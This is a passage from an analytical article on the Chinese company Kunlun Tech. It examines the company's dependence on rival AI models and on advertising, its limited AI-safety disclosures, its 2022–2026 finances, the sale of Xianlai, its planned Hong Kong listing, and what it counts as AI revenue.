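The argument is strongest for text models. In August 2026 Tiangong was outside the top ten in SuperCLUE, a ranking of Chinese language models. The Tiangong app had 3.06 million monthly users in June, compared with about 130 million for DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. In the first half of 2025, Kunlun Tech earned only 65 million yuan from selling access to its models, less than 2% of its revenue. Its ApiFree service openly resells access to GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which it buys in bulk and sells at a higher price. The February staff rules also support the argument, because they required employees to use American coding tools, though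 the company's own SkyClaw model did not come out until three months later.

For video, Kunlun Tech has a strong model of its own but also uses its rivals' models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released its Seedance 2.5 video model on 31 July 2026, and Kunlun Tech added it to SkyProduction within days. The company also uses Kling, from the Chinese video company Kuaishou. In March it announced that its own model, SkyReels-V4, ranked first in the world in two categories of video with sound, in tests by the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis. In August it claimed only that the model had been in the "first tier" when it came out, so the lead may have been brief or narrow. A studio tool can reasonably offer several models because each suits different shots. It is unclear how much Kunlun Tech depends on its rivals, because it has not published how much of DramaWave's footage comes from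 SkyReels or how much it pays them.

The charge applies least to music, where Kunlun Tech makes both the model and the product. The company reports that Mureka V8 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's rankings for vocals and instrumentals. Its later claim that V9.5 beats the American service Suno and Google's Lyria is weaker, because the company names no test.

Kunlun Tech's dependence on advertising is harder to dispute. Selling expenses were 69% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the company attributed their growth to marketing and to channel fees, the charges for distribution and payment. A strategy executive at another company told 北京商报 that, throughout the overseas short-drama trade, AI makes series cheaper to produce but not cheaper to promote. Across short-drama apps worldwide, only 8.6% of new users remain after 30 days. Kunlun Tech did not answer the newspaper's questions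 about its own retention or the cost of gaining a user. Its own video model lowers production costs, but finding an audience is the larger expense, and for that the company still depends on other companies' platforms.

### What the company discloses about safety

Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维) treats AI safety mainly as a financial risk in its disclosures. In its annual report for 2023, the company warned that ethical or legal disputes over its AI could damage its reputation and lead to fines, compensation and losses. It repeated the warning almost word for word in its *2024年半年度报告* (2024). The warning does not explain how the company checks its models for harm.

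The August 2026 account of the first half covers more than a dozen model and product releases but mentions no safety tests for them. That month the company also published draft rules on environmental, social and governance reporting, which will apply if it completes its planned Hong Kong listing. 昆仑万维's *环境、社会及管治（ESG）管理制度（草案）* (2026) lists topics to assess each year, including carbon emissions, workplace safety and bribery, but not AI safety or model testing. The list also includes "product responsibility", which could cover both if the company interprets it that way.

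China requires providers to register generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland, and registration involves a security assessment. Tiangong completed registration in November 2023, so it must have had an assessment, but the company's August account doesn't include the results or any registration details for the 2026 models. Some of those models may not need registration, because the rule does not cover services offered only to users abroad, where Kunlun Tech earns nearly all its revenue.

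## How the company pays for its AI work

Until 2023, Kunlun Tech could pay for its AI research from the profits of its older businesses, but its spending then outgrew those profits. In 2025 it spent 1.68 billion yuan (about US$235 million) on research and 4.18 billion yuan on selling its products, and its operations used more cash than they brought in.

| Period (millions of yuan) | Revenue | Research expenses | Selling expenses | Operating cash flow | Net profit attributable to shareholders |
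|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,736 | about 690 | – | 831 | 1,153 |
| 2023 | 4,915 | 970 | – | 885 | 1,258 |
| 2024 | 5,662 | 1,543 | 2,304 | 290 | −1,595 |
| 2025 | 8,198 | 1,676 | 4,182 | −736 | −1,593 |
| First half of 2026 | 5,359 | – | – | – | 1,088 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,578 | – | about 2,480 | – | −1,085 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 8,937 | – | – | – | 2.6 |

A dash means no figure is available. The research figure for 2022 is calculated from the 40.2% growth that 昆仑万维 reported for 2023. The selling figure for the third quarter of 2026 is calculated from the share of revenue that 中财网 reported, 69.3%.

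Kunlun Tech's annual report gives a 2025 loss attributable to shareholders of 1.593 billion yuan, or 1.725 billion excluding one-off gains. Press reports use one figure or the other, rounded to about 1.6 billion or 1.73 billion. The group as a whole lost 2.117 billion, but the outside owners of its subsidiaries bore 525 million of that.

The company covered its 2025 cash shortfall with outside funding and cash from its own investments. Loans and new investment brought in 574 million yuan more than it paid out to lenders and investors. That probably includes the 300 million that its associated fund and Inkeverse's subsidiary put into Skywork AI Inc. Investing activities brought in a net 418 million yuan, partly by redeeming short-term financial products. The group ended the year with 1.79 billion yuan in cash, more than it had at the start, and paid no dividend.

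### Opera's contribution

Opera is the group's largest source of revenue. Its segment brought in 4.38 billion yuan in 2025, or 53% of the total. The annual report's breakdown by product gives a slightly higher share, 56%, for search and advertising together, because the advertising line is "mainly" Opera's but includes some advertising in other apps.

Search produced more gross profit than advertising on about half as much revenue. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) was 96%, compared with 44% for advertising. Advertising's margin fell by seven percentage points in a year.

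Kunlun Tech cannot spend Opera's money as freely as its own, because it does not own all of Opera. Opera can pass money to Kunlun Tech by paying a dividend, but about 31 cents of every dollar goes to Opera's other shareholders. Opera can also buy back shares from Kunlun Tech, as its 2026 programme allows. Kunlun Tech can also sell some of its Opera shares to other investors. It could sell nearly 19% of Opera and still hold a majority, but it would give up that share of future profits.

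The group's cash flow statement does not show how much Opera has paid its parent, because payments between companies in the same group cancel out in consolidated accounts. If Opera had paid out all its 2025 profit, the parent's share would have been about US$75 million (530 million yuan), or about a third of the group's research spending.

Some of the profit was also not cash. The group recorded 275 million yuan of gains in 2025 from revaluing financial assets, mostly assets that Opera holds. Opera could also pay dividends from earlier savings, so a single year's profit does not strictly limit its dividends, but that profit is too small to fund the AI business alone.

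In 2025, Opera earned about 770 million yuan while the group lost 2.117 billion, so the rest of the group lost roughly 2.9 billion. That loss includes a 276 million yuan write-down of assets, mainly goodwill and other intangibles, so not all of it came from AI.

Opera has at least kept growing. In the first half of 2026 its revenue rose 24% to US$354 million, according to the company's August article on 第一财经. Its adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs) rose 31% to US$84 million. Opera (2026) then reported third-quarter results at the top end of its guidance. These results don't fit the view of the internet analyst Ding Daoshi, who told a newspaper in August that the browser business had peaked.

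### Profits and losses on investments

Kunlun Tech also owns stakes in other companies, which have included iQiyi, a Chinese video service, and Pony.ai, a self-driving company that listed in Hong Kong in November 2025. When the value of a stake changes, Kunlun Tech may have to record a profit or loss even if it sells nothing. These changes can move its results by a billion yuan or more for reasons unrelated to its products.

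One-off items, mostly gains on financial assets, supplied 599 million of Kunlun Tech's 1,258 million yuan net profit in 2023. In the first half of 2024 the company lost 389 million yuan, which it blamed largely on the falling value of investments such as iQiyi. Its 2025 loss came from the cost of running the business. Investments as a whole raised earnings that year, with 1.6 million yuan of investment income and 275 million yuan of revaluation gains, although the company's annual report again cited investment losses as a cause of the weak results.

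The swings were largest in 2026. Kunlun Tech lost 887 million yuan in the first quarter, according to 东方财富网's *昆仑万维筹划赴港上市 拟清空所持闲徕互娱股权套现7.5亿元* (2026). The company attributed the loss to a fall in the market value of its holdings in March and said they had recovered in April. It then reported a first-half profit of 1.088 billion, which implies a profit of about 1.975 billion in the second quarter. A third-quarter loss of 1.085 billion, reported in Quartr's *Kunlun Tech Co Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026), reduced the profit for the first nine months to 2.6 million.

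Kunlun Tech credited the first-half profit to a recovery in its investments. More specifically, the profit appears to have come from one-off gains. Excluding one-off items, the company lost 891 million yuan in the first quarter, 1.088 billion in the third and 1.546 billion over the first nine months, so it must have made about 433 million in the second. The other 1.54 billion of second-quarter profit came from one-off gains.

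Much of this probably came from giving up control of the chip company Aijie Kexin. Under Chinese accounting rules, a company that loses control of a subsidiary must revalue the stake it keeps and record any increase as a gain. Kunlun Tech's remaining stake was worth about 1.97 billion yuan. If this explanation is right, the year's largest profit brought Kunlun Tech no cash, because the investors' money went to Aijie Kexin.

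Kunlun Tech's figures without one-off items still include some investment results, because the company counts the gains and losses of its specialist investment subsidiaries as ordinary business. In 2025 these came to a loss of 77 million yuan. The loss in the third quarter of 2026 may therefore reflect falling investment values as well as operating costs.

### The sale of Xianlai

On 10 August 2026 Kunlun Tech agreed to sell its 99% stake in Xianlai for 750 million yuan. It had spent over 3.5 billion yuan on the card-game company. According to Kunlun Tech's notice of the sale, the buyer had to pay 375 million yuan by 30 September 2026 and owes another 125 million on each of the next three anniversaries of that payment. Xianlai also owes a Kunlun Tech subsidiary 196 million yuan in dividends, which the buyer promised to settle within a year of the transfer. If paid in full, the sale price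 and dividends will bring the group about 946 million yuan.

The price is about ten times Xianlai's 2025 net profit, which is listed in the notice as 72 million yuan. Kunlun Tech says it will use the money for day-to-day operations. The first instalment would cover two weeks of selling expenses at the third-quarter rate, and the full 946 million yuan would cover about five weeks.

There is some doubt about payment for Kunlun Tech's stake in Xianlai, which it plans to sell for 750 million yuan. 黄 (2026) reports in *为聚焦AGI与AIGC，昆仑万维拟以7.5亿元出售闲徕互娱股权，后者代表作有熊猫四川麻将* that the buyer was founded only in April 2026 and has registered capital of 10 million yuan. Its sole owner, Xiong Liang, already held the other 1% of Xianlai. Kunlun Tech says he has no ties to its directors, executives or ten largest shareholders.

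Wang Chao, founder of the research firm Wenyuan Think Tank, called the sale reasonable in the short term but questioned whether such a new company would pay on time (于, 2026, *7.5亿元卖掉游戏公司，“烧钱”赌AI与买量，昆仑万维腾挪资产铺垫赴港二次上市*). The published terms include no collateral or guarantee. Kunlun Tech can charge 0.05% a day on late payments and can cancel the deal once a payment is more than 15 working days late.

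The buyer may be counting on Xianlai's earnings to pay the later instalments. Xianlai's operations generated 112 million yuan of cash in 2025, close to the 125 million due each year. But they generated only 5.5 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Xianlai also has to pay the dividends. It is unclear whether the buyer paid the first instalment by the September deadline.

### The planned Hong Kong listing

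Kunlun Tech could raise much more by selling shares. On the day it announced the Xianlai deal, it said it planned to issue H shares (Hong Kong-traded shares in a mainland Chinese company) while keeping its Shenzhen listing.

In *关于筹划发行 H 股股票并上市相关事项的提示性公告* (2026), Kunlun Tech (昆仑万维) said it was planning to list H shares in Hong Kong to expand internationally, gain access to foreign capital and strengthen its brand. It had not settled the size or price of the offering. The plan needed approval from shareholders, the Chinese securities regulator and the Hong Kong exchange, and the company would have 24 months from the shareholder vote to complete it. It is unclear whether shareholders have voted or how far the plan has advanced since August.

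The company was worth 56.9 billion yuan on the day of the announcement. At that price, new shares equal to 5% of the company would raise about 2.8 billion yuan, enough to cover more than a year and a half of research spending at the 2025 level. The actual sum would depend on the share price in Hong Kong, and existing shareholders, including Zhou Yahui, would own a smaller part of the company.

Kunlun Tech can follow the example of two Chinese model developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Wang argues that selling Xianlai helps Kunlun Tech present itself as an AI company too, and that this matters because investors often value games companies at less than ten times their profit and AI companies at many times more. The share of Kunlun Tech's revenue that actually comes from AI is therefore important.

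### What counts as AI revenue

The Tiangong AI segment grew from 12% of group revenue in 2024 to 29% in 2025 and 48% in the first nine months of 2026. It includes more than AI products:

| Tiangong AI revenue (millions of yuan) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Short drama | 168 | 1,617 |
| AI software and technology | 39 | 205 |
| Games, advertising and other | 467 | 546 |
| Total (rounded) | 673 | 2,369 |

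In 2024, more than two thirds of "AI" revenue came from games, advertising and other items. In 2025, about the same share came from short dramas, many of which had human actors. The annual report describes DramaWave's live-action catalogue at length and says that AI dramas became a fast-growing share of new releases in the first quarter of 2026. Most short-drama revenue in 2025 therefore probably did not come from AI-made shows.

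The AI software line is the closest to a direct measure of what customers pay for AI. It made up 2.5% of group revenue in 2025, with a gross margin of 32%, after costing more than it earned in 2024. It is an imperfect measure of what the company's own models earn, because Kunlun Tech also resells access to other companies' models, and its own models may help earn revenue recorded elsewhere, such as in StarMaker.

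Kunlun Tech often quotes annualised revenue (ARR), one month's receipts multiplied by twelve. In its annual report for 2024, the company put DramaWave's receipts at about US$10 million a month in March 2025. By December its whole short-drama business was taking in nearly US$36 million a month, which it reported as an ARR of over US$400 million. It recorded about US$227 million in short-drama revenue for 2025. The ARR was much higher because it was based on the best month of a fast-growing year.

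In July 2026 the company announced that Tiangong AI's ARR had passed US$800 million, or about US$67 million a month, with over US$700 million from short drama and over US$100 million from AI tools (第一财经, *昆仑万维：天工AI业务ARR突破8亿美元*, 2026). The segment's recorded revenue for the first nine months was 4.321 billion yuan, or roughly US$68 million a month. The July figure was therefore a fair guide to the segment's size in 2026, although the recorded revenue also includes games and advertising.

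Kunlun Tech describes its short-drama revenue with the usual Chinese term for annual recurring revenue, which suggests customers who keep paying, as they do for office software. The term is harder to defend for short-drama apps, which lose most new users within a month and have to keep replacing them.

Kunlun Tech's short-drama business took in nearly US$100 million in September 2026, according to *昆仑万维(300418)：26Q3收入维持高速增长 9月短剧月流水近1亿美元 AI大幅提升产能效率* (陈, 陈 and 赵, 2026). By then DramaWave was making nearly all of its new series with AI, but viewers may still have been paying for older live-action ones. Kunlun Tech has not published its revenue from dramas made with its own video models.

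The savings from AI are limited too. The whole group spent 243 million yuan producing content in 2025, equal to 15% of short-drama revenue. If AI had cut that to zero, the saving would have paid for three weeks of that year's selling expenses.

### Advertising and the wait for profit

Most of the growth in spending has gone toward finding customers. Selling expenses rose by 1.88 billion yuan in 2025, fourteen times the increase in research expenses. Research expenses fell from 27% of revenue to 20%, and the number of research staff fell by 6% to 1,457. Some of the research budget goes to Opera's browsers. The cost of inference, meaning the computing needed to run models for users, more than doubled but was only 105 million yuan.

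In the third quarter of 2026, Kunlun Tech spent more on selling than in all of 2024. Its gross margin reached 74%, leaving about 2.66 billion yuan after direct costs, but selling expenses were 2.48 billion. That left about 180 million to cover research and administration, which in 2025 had averaged about 420 million and 316 million a quarter, respectively. At this level of advertising, the company cannot make a profit without gains on its investments.

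Wang sees the advertising as a sign that the company has little to protect it from competitors. He thinks it should stop spending heavily on general-purpose models, where he says it has no clear advantage, and concentrate on applications such as drama and music. This change might improve the company's finances, but less than he suggests, because research costs far less than advertising. If all research had stopped in 2025, the group would still have made a loss.

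One defence of the spending is that it buys growth while the market is still forming. Revenue from short-drama apps outside China rose from US$87 million in 2023 to US$2.06 billion in 2025, according to the data firm Diandian, quoted by 于, and the leading companies are still competing for market share. Kunlun Tech's apps have the most monthly users in that market. That defence holds only if the company can later advertise less without losing its audience, which it has not yet tried.

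Management has been too optimistic about profit before. In its report for the first half of 2024, the company wrote that AI might need another one to two years to produce revenue and profit on a large scale. Two years later, AI was producing large-scale revenue but not large-scale profit.

陈 and colleagues at the broker Guotai Haitong, who recommend the shares, expect Kunlun Tech to earn 0.20 yuan a share in 2026, 0.22 in 2027 and 1.12 in 2028. With about 1.285 billion shares, that is a profit of roughly 260 million yuan, 280 million and 1.4 billion. To meet the 2026 forecast, the company would have to earn about 250 million in the fourth quarter, after losing more than a billion in the third. It lost 927 million in the same quarter of 2025.
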